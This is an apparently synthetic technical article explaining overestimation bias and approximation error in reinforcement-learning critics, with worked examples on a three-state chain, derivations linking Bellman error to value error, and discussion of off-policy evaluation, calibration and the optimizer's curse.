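# Overestimation bias and approximation error in learned critics

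## What a critic predicts and what counts as an error

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of these agents contain a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from the agent's situation. The agent uses these estimates to learn, and often to choose its next action, so errors in them can change what it does. In several widely used algorithms, the estimates are too high on average, which researchers call overestimation bias. Approximation error is a broader term for any error that arises because the critic is a simplified function, usually a neural network, that has to fit many situations from limited data.

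Overestimation bias and approximation error are both defined by comparing the critic's prediction with a correct value. More than one value could count as correct, as a very small example can show.

### A chain of three states

At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a next state *s′*. Its policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks actions, and the rule may involve chance. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. The return from any point in an episode is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

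$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a chain of three states, S1, S2 and S3, ordered from top to bottom. In each state the agent can go up or down. Going up from S1 ends the episode with a reward of 0, going down from S3 ends it with a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in S1 and always goes down receives the reward on its third move, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Its return is 0.9 from S2 and 1 from S3. Because of the discount, the return is higher when the agent reaches the reward sooner. If γ were 1, going up from S2 would be as good as going down, since the agent could turn round later and still receive the full reward.

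The true value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average return that follows when the agent starts in *s* and acts by π. The true value of a state and action, Q^π(s, a), is the average return when the agent first takes *a* and acts by π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach in every state, and Q* stands for its action values. On the chain they are:

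| State | Q* of going up | Q* of going down |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| S2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| S3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going up from S2 still has a fairly high value because Q* measures the return when the agent plays optimally afterwards. The agent wastes two moves and then walks down to the reward, so the value is 0.9 × 0.81.

### How a critic learns

The simplest way to estimate a value is to run the policy many times and average the returns, a method that goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation. It has to wait for the end of each episode, and a single return can land far from the average because it adds up many chance events. Temporal difference learning, or TD learning, updates the estimate after every step instead:

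$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here η is a step size, and r + γV(s′) is the target. The bracket is the TD error. It measures the Bellman error on a single transition, but with the opposite sign, because the Bellman error is the critic's output minus the expected target. The target includes the critic's own estimate V(s′), so the critic learns partly from itself, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping gives lower variance than Monte Carlo estimation, but any error in V(s′) passes into V(s).

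Q-learning applies the same idea to actions and aims directly at Q*. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

with the second term set to zero when the episode ends at *s′*. The maximum stands for the best next action, and when the estimates are noisy it also introduces maximization bias, an upward push on the target. In Murphy's run of Q-learning on the chain, every entry starts at 0 and η is 1. The first episode wanders between states and finally leaves S3 at the bottom, and only one entry changes: Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second episode the move from S2 to S3 has the target 0.9 × 1, so Q(S2, down) becomes 0.9. The third episode brings Q(S1, down) to 0.81. News of the reward travels back one state per episode, and until it reaches S1 the critic's output there is too low by 0.81.

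Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn about one policy from data that another policy gathered. It learns about the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, while the agent that collects the data may make random moves to explore. An on-policy method learns about the policy that collects the data. SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. The two methods can therefore learn different values from the same environment, and both can be correct.

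A table can hold the values for three states, but a video game has too many states for one. DQN, the deep Q-network that Google DeepMind researchers tested on Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) describes a version with about 1.5 million parameters that takes the last four screen frames as input and outputs one value for each action. All states share the same parameters, so correcting one estimate also changes others.

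DQN also uses a replay buffer and a target network. The buffer stores a million past transitions, and training draws small random batches from it. Each transition can therefore be used many times, and the examples in a batch are less alike than consecutive frames would be. Because the buffer holds experience from older versions of the policy, its data are off-policy. The target network is a copy of the critic that computes the training targets and stays fixed for 10,000 steps between refreshes. Without it, every update to the critic would also change the target of the next update.

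Taking a maximum over actions is hard when the actions are continuous, as with the forces on a robot's joints. An actor-critic method avoids this maximization by training a second network, the actor, to pick actions. The critic estimates the value of the actor's policy, and training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates.

### The error depends on the policy

Value error is the critic's output minus the true value of the policy under evaluation:

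$$\text{value error} = \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A positive value error means that the estimate is too high. The definition also needs to specify the policy π, which could be the agent's current policy with random exploration switched off, the optimal policy, or the policy as deployed, with exploration included. A common form of exploration is ε-greedy action selection, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

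Suppose a critic for the chain outputs 0.81, 0.9 and 1. We can compare these outputs with the values of three policies. The half-trained policy below goes up from S1 and down everywhere else. The noisy policy is the optimal one with ε = 0.2, so it goes down nine times in ten.

| State | Critic's output | True value, optimal policy | True value, half-trained policy | True value, noisy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
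| S1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.69 |
| S2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| S3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The critic is exact for the optimal policy. For the half-trained policy, it is right in two states and too high by 0.81 in the third. For the noisy policy, it is a little too high everywhere. Noise does not always lower the true value. Adding the same 20% of random moves to the half-trained policy raises the true value of S1 from 0 to about 0.07, because the agent now sometimes moves down by chance.

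The gap can be much larger where a random move is dangerous. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) uses a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest safe route takes eleven steps along the edge, so the optimal value of the start is −11 without discounting. An agent that follows this route with ε = 0.1 falls off the cliff in nearly one crossing in five. A critic that outputs −11 is therefore correct for the optimal policy but greatly overestimates the agent's actual average return.

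In an actor-critic method, choosing the reference policy is fairly easy because the actor supplies it. Q-learning has no separate actor. Van Hasselt and colleagues instead ran the best policy produced during training for several episodes and compared its actual discounted returns with the critic's estimates. That comparison is fair at the end of training but can mislead earlier. If the agent's current policy earns 2 and the critic outputs 2, the estimate is correct, but it looks far too low compared with a fully trained policy that earns 20.

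Waltz and Okhrin instead check the critic against the current greedy policy. At intervals during training, they start episodes from random states, always take the action with the highest estimate, and average the difference between each estimate and the return that followed. They argue that the critic evaluates the greedy policy because the Q-learning target already assumes greedy actions. This seems the better test of a critic in mid-training, though it leaves out the exploration noise.

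The reward in the definition also has to be the reward used in training. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, training clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The published game scores were undiscounted, and in the main evaluation 5% of actions were random. If such a critic outputs 8, it is predicting a discounted sum of clipped rewards, so the difference between 8 and the game score is not a value error.

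### Bias, variance and the ranking of actions

Errors can be systematic or scattered. For an estimator of a fixed quantity, Waltz and Okhrin define bias as the estimator's average minus the true quantity, and variance as the average squared distance from its own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose we train two kinds of critic several times each and compare their predictions for S2, whose true value is 0.9. If the first kind predicts 0.8 in half of the runs and 1.0 in the other half, its bias is zero and its variance is 0.01. If the second kind predicts 1.0 every time, its bias is 0.1 and its variance is zero. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but averaging several critics reduces the error only for the first kind.

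When researchers report the bias of a single trained critic, they usually average over states instead of training runs. Overestimation then means a positive average value error, whatever its cause. The average can be zero even when individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel. The agent with the least biased critic also doesn't always perform best. On a small version of the game Space Invaders, Waltz and Okhrin got the highest return from an algorithm whose estimates were far too low.

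One reason is that a greedy agent uses only the order of the estimates. Adding 5 to all six entries of the chain's Q* table doesn't change the agent's behavior, even though every value is then wrong by 5. But raising only Q(S2, up) by 0.2, from 0.729 to 0.929, puts it above the 0.9 for going down. The agent then goes up from S2 to S1, comes back down, and repeats this forever without reaching the reward. According to the Q* table, a single wrong turn reduces the return by only 0.171, but the agent repeats it every second step, and the discounted losses add up to 0.171 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9, the whole value of the state.

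A uniform error is also hard to keep uniform during training. If every entry is 1 too high, S3 has 2 for going down and 1.81 for going up. The next time the agent goes down from S3, the episode ends, so the target is just the reward, and with η = 1 the entry drops to 1. The entry for going up is still 1.81, so the greedy action in S3 is wrong until further updates correct it. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that overestimation in practice differs between states and actions, and that bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better.

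The harm from uneven error depends on the gap in value between the actions. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that noise does little harm when the gap is much larger than the noise, because the worse action rarely looks better, or when the gap is very small, because the worse action is nearly as good. The harm occurs when the gap and the noise are of similar size. The paper adds that bias passed along by updates can make even a clearly bad action look best if that action leads to states with inflated values.

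Errors can also occur in states the agent rarely visits. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) trained a table-based agent on a gridworld small enough to solve exactly, where the optimal value of the starting state is 6.38. Over ten runs, the greedy policy chose an optimal action in nearly every state, although the largest value error per run averaged 0.34. In the run the paper maps, the error was concentrated in states off the agent's usual path.

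Critics in larger systems often have more trouble ranking actions. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, warns that a critic can recognize successful attempts and still fail to pick better actions. The critic can score well overall by separating easy states from hard ones, but this doesn't help an agent choose between actions in a single state. *RankQ* (2026) measured how often critics in a cube-stacking task ranked successful actions above several kinds of worse ones. The critic that learned from TD targets alone had the lowest accuracy.

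A critic that ranks states poorly can still help choose actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic compared the states that followed from different candidate actions and ordered only 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% when the two values were close and 71% in the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps. Choosing among four candidates by the critic's value raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote.

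A critic's ranking can therefore be good even when its numbers are wrong, and numbers that are exact for one policy can be wrong for the policy the agent follows. A person who expects 0.81 and receives 0.69 on average has made a mistake. It is less clear that the noisy agent in S1 has made one, because its critic's 0.81 is correct for a policy that the agent never quite follows. What does it take for a critic's output to be the agent's expectation?

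## How one-step errors add up and how value error is measured

A critic's expectation of future reward should be close to the reward that follows on average. Ordinary training gives little direct evidence of whether it is, because TD learning compares each output only with a bootstrapped target. A critic can be close to every target and still be far from the true values, because small errors add up from step to step.

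### From one-step errors to value error

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, work out how the errors accumulate. They start from a critic whose training has left a TD error δ at each state and action, measured as the target minus the output:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s',a')] - \delta(s,a)$$

The next action *a′* comes from the policy π under evaluation. The same equation holds for the estimate on the right, so we can substitute it into itself:

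$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) = r_t - \delta_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} - \delta_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s_{t+2},a_{t+2})\big]$$

Each further substitution replaces an estimate with a reward, a TD error and a later estimate. At the end of the episode, *T*, no estimates remain:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i - \delta_i)\right]$$

The critic's output equals the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of the TD errors still to come. The expected return is the true value, so the value error is the negative of that sum.

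Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove the same result with the opposite sign convention. Their ε is the Bellman error, and they write Δ for the value error. In slightly different notation, the result is:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x,\,b} d^\pi(x,b)\,\varepsilon(x,b)$$

The sum runs over every state *x* and action *b*, and *d*^π is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each pair, starting from (*s*, *a*). A visit *k* steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^k, so the shares add up to 1. The factor in front of the sum cancels the (1 − γ) and leaves the same discounted sum as before. The output is too low when δ in the 2018 paper is positive and too high when ε in the 2022 paper is positive.

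In this example, the policy always goes down the chain of three states, γ = 0.9, and training leaves every output 0.1 above its target.

| State | Target | Critic's output | True value | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| S2 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| S1 | 0.981 | 1.081 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

If the Bellman error is 0.1 at every state, each state's value error is 0.1 plus γ times the value error of the next state. On a task that never ends, this adds up to a value error of 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99.

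Errors of mixed sign partly cancel. Suppose the Bellman errors along a very long episode are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. At γ = 0.99, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 7. If every error equals 1, the sum is 100. Systematic one-step errors therefore produce a much larger value error than scattered ones of the same size, though scattered errors also accumulate. Fujimoto and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that the variance of the estimates can rise quickly when the discount factor is large. They add that each training step reduces the error on one small batch of transitions, with no guarantee about the errors elsewhere.

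### Why a low training loss does not show accuracy

The training loss of a critic is usually the average squared TD error over a batch of transitions. A low loss looks like a sign of accuracy, but the Bellman error at a state and action is a difference between two value errors:

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

If the critic is too high both now and one step later, most of the error cancels.

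Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with two critics. The first outputs the true value plus 1 everywhere, so its Bellman error is 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The second adds +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its expected error at the next step is zero, so it doesn't offset the error at the current step, and the absolute Bellman error is 1. Both critics are wrong by 1 at every state and action, yet their Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. If the first critic were 100 too high everywhere instead of 1, its Bellman error would match the second critic's, even though its values would be wrong by 100 times as much.

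These examples are near the limits of what can happen. If the average absolute Bellman error is *C*, the average absolute value error lies between *C*/(1 + γ) and *C*/(1 − γ), provided both averages are taken over the policy's long-run mix of states and actions. With *C* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.5 to 100. A uniform offset gives the upper limit. The lower limit occurs when two states lead to each other and the critic is about 0.5 too high in one and 0.5 too low in the other, so the two value errors add in the Bellman error instead of canceling.

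The range assumes that we know the Bellman error everywhere the policy goes. If the data has gaps, the value error has no upper limit. Suppose the only action in state *s*₀ leads to state *s*₁ and every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The dataset contains one transition, from *s*₀ to *s*₁. A critic that outputs 50 for *s*₀ and 50/0.99, about 50.5, for *s*₁ has a Bellman error of 0 on this dataset but a value error of 50 at *s*₀. The same construction works with any number in place of 50. Conversely, a critic that outputs 0 for *s*₀ and −50.5 for *s*₁ is right about *s*₀ but has a Bellman error of 50 there. In both cases, the Bellman error and value error at *s*₀ differ because the critic is wrong about *s*₁, and the dataset has no transition from *s*₁ that could reveal this mistake.

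An accurate critic can also have a high loss. If the last step of an episode gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the exact critic outputs 1 and has a squared TD error of 1 on every such transition. This loss comes entirely from the randomness of the reward.

### Three ways to fit a critic to the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy came from a fully trained agent. Both the policy and the simulator were deterministic, so the TD error on a transition was also the exact Bellman error. The researchers collected a million transitions with the policy and fitted critics to them by three methods:

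- Bellman residual minimization reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′) by adjusting both estimates.
- Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, reduces the same difference but takes the next estimate from a target network, so that a training step adjusts only Q(s, a).
- Monte Carlo regression fits the critic to the observed returns and does not bootstrap.

Bellman residual minimization generally reached the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo regression, but it typically had the highest value error of the three. The table gives the final results for the two methods that bootstrap. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value on the task.

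| Task | Bellman error, residual minimization | Value error, residual minimization | Bellman error, FQE | Value error, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Ant | 2.54 | 0.16 | 37.95 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |

On Humanoid, FQE had about 40 times the squared Bellman error but a third of the value error. But FQE was better on both measures on Hopper. All the value errors were fairly small because the data came from the policy being evaluated.

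The gap widened when the data came from a noisier policy. At the highest noise level, half of the actions were uniformly random and the rest had random noise added. At this level on Humanoid, residual minimization had a squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 0.63, which means it missed by nearly two thirds of the average true value. FQE's errors were 484 and 0.10, respectively. FQE had the lower value error on all 25 off-policy datasets, although several of its HalfCheetah runs diverged at the two lowest noise levels and the averages exclude those runs.

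A smaller experiment gives figures for Monte Carlo regression. The researchers trained each critic on a single episode of 1,000 transitions and measured both errors on the same transitions. On HalfCheetah, the average absolute Bellman error was 0.41 for residual minimization, 0.76 for FQE and 2.76 for Monte Carlo regression. The average value errors, in units of return, were in the opposite order, at 23.39, 8.89 and 2.75. The test favors Monte Carlo regression because its training targets were the true values of the tested states. Still, the two errors were only loosely linked, as the ratio of value error to Bellman error ranged from 0.7 to 77 across the five tasks and three methods.

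FQE can succeed with a high Bellman error because its updates can reduce the value error. An exact update of every state and action multiplies the largest value error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 69 updates are enough to halve it. When transitions are missing, FQE depends on the network's estimates for actions outside the data, and an update still helps if those estimates are accurate enough. Residual minimization can lower its loss by changing those estimates, as in the two-state example.

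The Bellman error is still useful for tracking a single method on data from the policy itself. Among 60 critics trained by residual minimization, its correlation with value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across tasks. On transitions from a mildly noisy policy, the correlation for the same critics was negative on all five tasks, so critics with lower Bellman error on those transitions tended to be less accurate.

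### Measuring value error by running the policy

To measure value error directly, a researcher freezes the critic and the policy, runs the policy from a set of state-action pairs, and adds up the discounted rewards from each run. If outcomes are random, the researcher averages several runs from each pair. The estimated error is the critic's output minus this average.

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues tracked overestimation in continuous control by comparing the critic's average output over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer. This gives the mean value error but not the error at any particular state. The 2022 experiments measured both by resetting the simulator to each state and action in the test set and running the policy for 1,000 steps. One run per starting point was enough because nothing in the run was random.

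In a noisy task, one run is not enough to estimate a state's value. If returns from the same state have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of their average is about 6 with 10 runs and about 0.6 with 1,000. Using enough runs matters most when measuring how much a critic's error varies between states. With a single run per state, the randomness of the returns adds to the measured variation, so even an exact critic would appear to have uneven errors.

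Time limits can create an apparent bias. The MuJoCo tasks stop after 1,000 steps, and the critic's input doesn't include the number of steps left. Standard practice, which the 2022 experiments followed, is to set the next value to zero only if the episode ends early, and to bootstrap as usual if it reaches the time limit. The critic therefore learns to predict the return of an episode without a time limit. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, so that the true value is 100. If a measurement starts at step 900 and counts rewards only up to the limit, the return is about 63, and an accurate critic appears to overestimate by about 37. Resetting the simulator and running for another 1,000 steps removes the problem, because a reward that far away has a weight of about 0.00004.

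Measuring error on states from the current policy's own episodes shows how well the critic predicts what the agent will experience. States from the replay buffer are closer to the critic's training data and include some that the current policy no longer reaches. If the policy picks the action in each state, neither set tests the critic on actions the policy wouldn't choose. In state S2 of the chain, for example, a critic might value going up at 0.89 instead of 0.729. The agent would still go down, so a measurement along its path would miss this error, even though a slightly higher value would make the agent go up.

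### Why the spread matters as well as the mean

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, measure both the mean and the spread. They run episodes with the current policy from random initial states, and at every state and action along the way they subtract the discounted return from the critic's output. Returns change a great deal during training, so they divide each difference by the size of the average return:

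$$\text{normalized bias} = \frac{\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)}{\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{s},\bar{a}\sim\pi}[Q^\pi(\bar{s},\bar{a})]\,\big|}$$

They then report the mean and standard deviation of this quantity. Suppose the average return is 100. A critic that is 10 too low everywhere has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0. A critic that is 30 too high at half of the states and 30 too low at the others has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The second critic's errors are more likely to give the wrong action the highest value, even though their mean is closer to zero.

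Chen and colleagues argue that the standard deviation of the bias is as important as its mean. In their tests on the simulated robot Ant, the method with the smaller standard deviation learned faster than one whose mean bias was slightly closer to zero. The two methods also compute their targets differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

The algorithm in these tests adds a bonus to the training target for randomness in the policy, so the measured return has to include the same bonus to be comparable. The normalized bias becomes unstable when the average return is close to zero, as it can be early in training or in tasks where gains and losses balance. The unnormalized error is easier to interpret in those cases.

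### Checking a critic without a simulator

All of this requires an environment where researchers can run the policy many times. In medicine, or on an expensive robot, they may have only logged data from another policy. Estimating a policy's value from such data is called off-policy evaluation.

FQE is a common method for it, and *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) divides it into two steps. The first trains a new critic on the logged transitions, with targets that use the actions of the policy under evaluation, π:

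$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\bar{Q}(s',a')] - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset and Q̄ is the target network. The second step estimates the policy's average return by averaging the new critic's outputs over the starting states and the actions the policy takes there.

FQE can be used to check an existing critic. If the original critic predicts 200 at the starting states and FQE estimates 120 for the same policy, the original is probably wrong. FQE avoids maximization bias because its target contains no maximum over actions. But it still bootstraps, and it must estimate values for the same actions missing from the data, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the original is right than disagreement is that it is wrong.

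*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurate such estimates are. Its benchmark, DOPE, supplies logged data and between 10 and 96 policies for each task. The true value of each policy comes from at least 1,000 actual episodes. The measures of accuracy include absolute error and rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, around 0 if the order is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it is reversed.

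The results depended heavily on the data. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for tasks where the data covered the environment well and the policies had learned from that same data, and 0.25 for tasks where the coverage was patchier and the policies came from elsewhere. Even with good data, accuracy varied from task to task. One version of FQE reached a rank correlation of 0.96 for a simulated walker that has to stand up, but −0.48 for a robot arm that has to insert a peg. For a running humanoid, its average error was 56, when the policies' returns ranged from roughly 0 to 80. No method did consistently well across all the tasks.

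Another version of FQE severely overestimated the value of poor policies on tasks where it did worse than a learned model of the environment. FQE can therefore fail to reveal overestimation, because its own estimates may also be too high.

Researchers can also estimate a policy's value by running it inside a learned model of the environment and adding up the predicted rewards. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) trained such a model on more than a million episodes from 80 environments, then fine-tuned it on DOPE's data for three of the simulated robots. It had a lower average error and a higher average rank correlation than FQE and every other method in the comparison. With data from a random policy on HalfCheetah, however, the model was much better than FQE at ranking policies but slightly worse at predicting their returns. Its rank correlation was 0.94 and its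 average error was 1,059, compared with −0.11 and 938 for FQE in the original DOPE results.

Someone with only logged data also has no simple way to tell which of these cases applies. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that off-policy evaluation methods have their own settings, which usually need tuning on information from outside the dataset. Existing approaches also lack a principled test of whether the data are sufficient for a reliable estimate.

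### Calibration as a weaker standard

Even if a critic can't be accurate at every state, researchers can check whether its value estimates are calibrated, meaning right on average. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes how a poorly calibrated critic distorts the policy updates of language models, which depend on the difference between the return and the critic's output.

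Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a version of calibration for critics that works without observed returns. Group together all the states to which the critic assigns the same value. The critic is Bellman calibrated if the average one-step target in each group equals that value:

$$\hat{V}(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\hat{V}(S') \,\big|\, \hat{V}(S)\big]$$

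All exact critics are calibrated, but so are some inaccurate ones. Suppose two equally common states lead to final rewards of 0 and 10. A critic that outputs 5 for both is calibrated but wrong by 5 each time. A critic that outputs the same value for every state can also be calibrated, if that value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

The calibration error is the root mean square gap between the two sides of the equation. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that it limits the value error:

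$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\big)$$

The value error here is also a root mean square. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabeling of the critic's outputs. It is large when the critic gives the same output to states with very different true values. *C* measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the data, and it equals 1 if the policy leaves the distribution of those states unchanged.

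The factor 1/(1 − γ) also relates Bellman error to value error, and the same cancellation occurs here. A critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a calibration error of only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A calibration error is therefore reassuring only if it is small relative to 1 − γ.

Calibration error does have two practical advantages. Researchers can estimate it from logged data if they correct for the difference between the logged actions and those of the policy under evaluation. The correction combines a model of the one-step target with weights on the logged actions, and it gives the right average target if either the model or the weights are right. Researchers can also reduce calibration error without retraining the critic. The method of van der Laan and Kallus fits a curve that converts the critic's old outputs into new ones, computes new targets from the converted outputs, and repeats. This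 can correct a critic whose outputs are too high everywhere or only at the top of the scale, but it cannot separate two states that originally had the same output.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar correction to an off-policy evaluation method that reweights the logged rewards instead of training a critic. The average error in the estimated policy value fell from 2.99 to 0.71 on a set of standard offline tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

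## Why taking the maximum inflates value estimates

One-step errors harm a critic most when they all have the same sign. Q-learning tends to produce such errors because its target uses the highest of several estimates, which tends to be too high even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The larger estimate is −1 only if both estimates are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is +1. Its average is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although both actions are worth 0.

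The general proof is almost as short. Let Q̂(a) be an unbiased estimate of Q(a) for each action, and let a° be the action that is truly best. The maximum over all actions can't be lower than the estimate for a°, since a° is one of them. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(a^\circ)\big] = Q(a^\circ) = \max_a Q(a)$$

The difference between the two ends is the maximization bias, which is positive whenever another action sometimes has a higher estimate than a°.

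### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. When several companies bid for the same drilling rights, the one with the highest estimate of their value tends to bid the most. The winner has therefore usually overestimated the value, even if the estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* later confirmed this with a formal model of such auctions.

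Thaler also describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The upward effect of picking the highest of many numbers can outweigh a general tendency to guess too low, so a critic whose estimates are slightly low on average can still produce targets that are too high.

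In an auction, many bidders estimate one object. A critic is more like a single decision maker who estimates several options and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler named this version the optimizer's curse in 2006. They measured it by the expected disappointment, which is the estimate for the chosen option minus that option's true value, averaged over many decisions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1:

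| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Disappointment is larger than maximization bias when the options differ. At Δ = 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the true value of the best option. The average disappointment is 0.54, and the additional 0.32 arises because the chosen option is sometimes a worse one. For a critic, 0.22 corresponds to the error measured against optimal behavior, and 0.54 to the error measured against what the greedy agent actually does.

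*The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. The average of the picked estimates overstates the value of the whole tree, even if each pick is the best one available on the evidence. A Q-learning target has the same structure, since chance determines the next state and the target uses the highest estimated action value there. But Q-learning then trains the critic on the inflated number.

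### How large the bias is

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias for a simple kind of noise. They assumed that *n* actions are equally good and that the function approximator adds an independent error to each estimate, drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]. Let *M* be the largest of these errors. *M* is below *x* only if all *n* errors are, so

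$$P(M \le x) = \left(\frac{x+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

It is easier to work with Y = (M + ε)/(2ε), which lies between 0 and 1. The probability that Y is below *y* is yⁿ, so its density is n yⁿ⁻¹ and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \int_0^1 y \cdot n y^{n-1}\,dy = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Converting back with M = 2εY − ε gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \frac{2\varepsilon n}{n+1} - \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

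With five actions and ε = 0.3, the maximum is too high by 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2 on average. The target multiplies this bias by γ, so at γ = 0.99 the target is too high by 0.198. With a single action there is no choice to make, so the bias is zero. As the number of actions grows, the bias approaches ε but can't exceed it, because no error is larger than ε.

Normally distributed errors have no such ceiling. Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), put the bias at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. *QSIM* (2026), a study of teams of learning agents, gives an upper limit on the bias of σ√(2 ln M) for *M* actions and errors with standard deviation σ. This limit grows slowly with *M*, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. The limit is 1.8σ for one agent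 with five actions and 5.7σ for ten such agents, which have nearly ten million joint actions.

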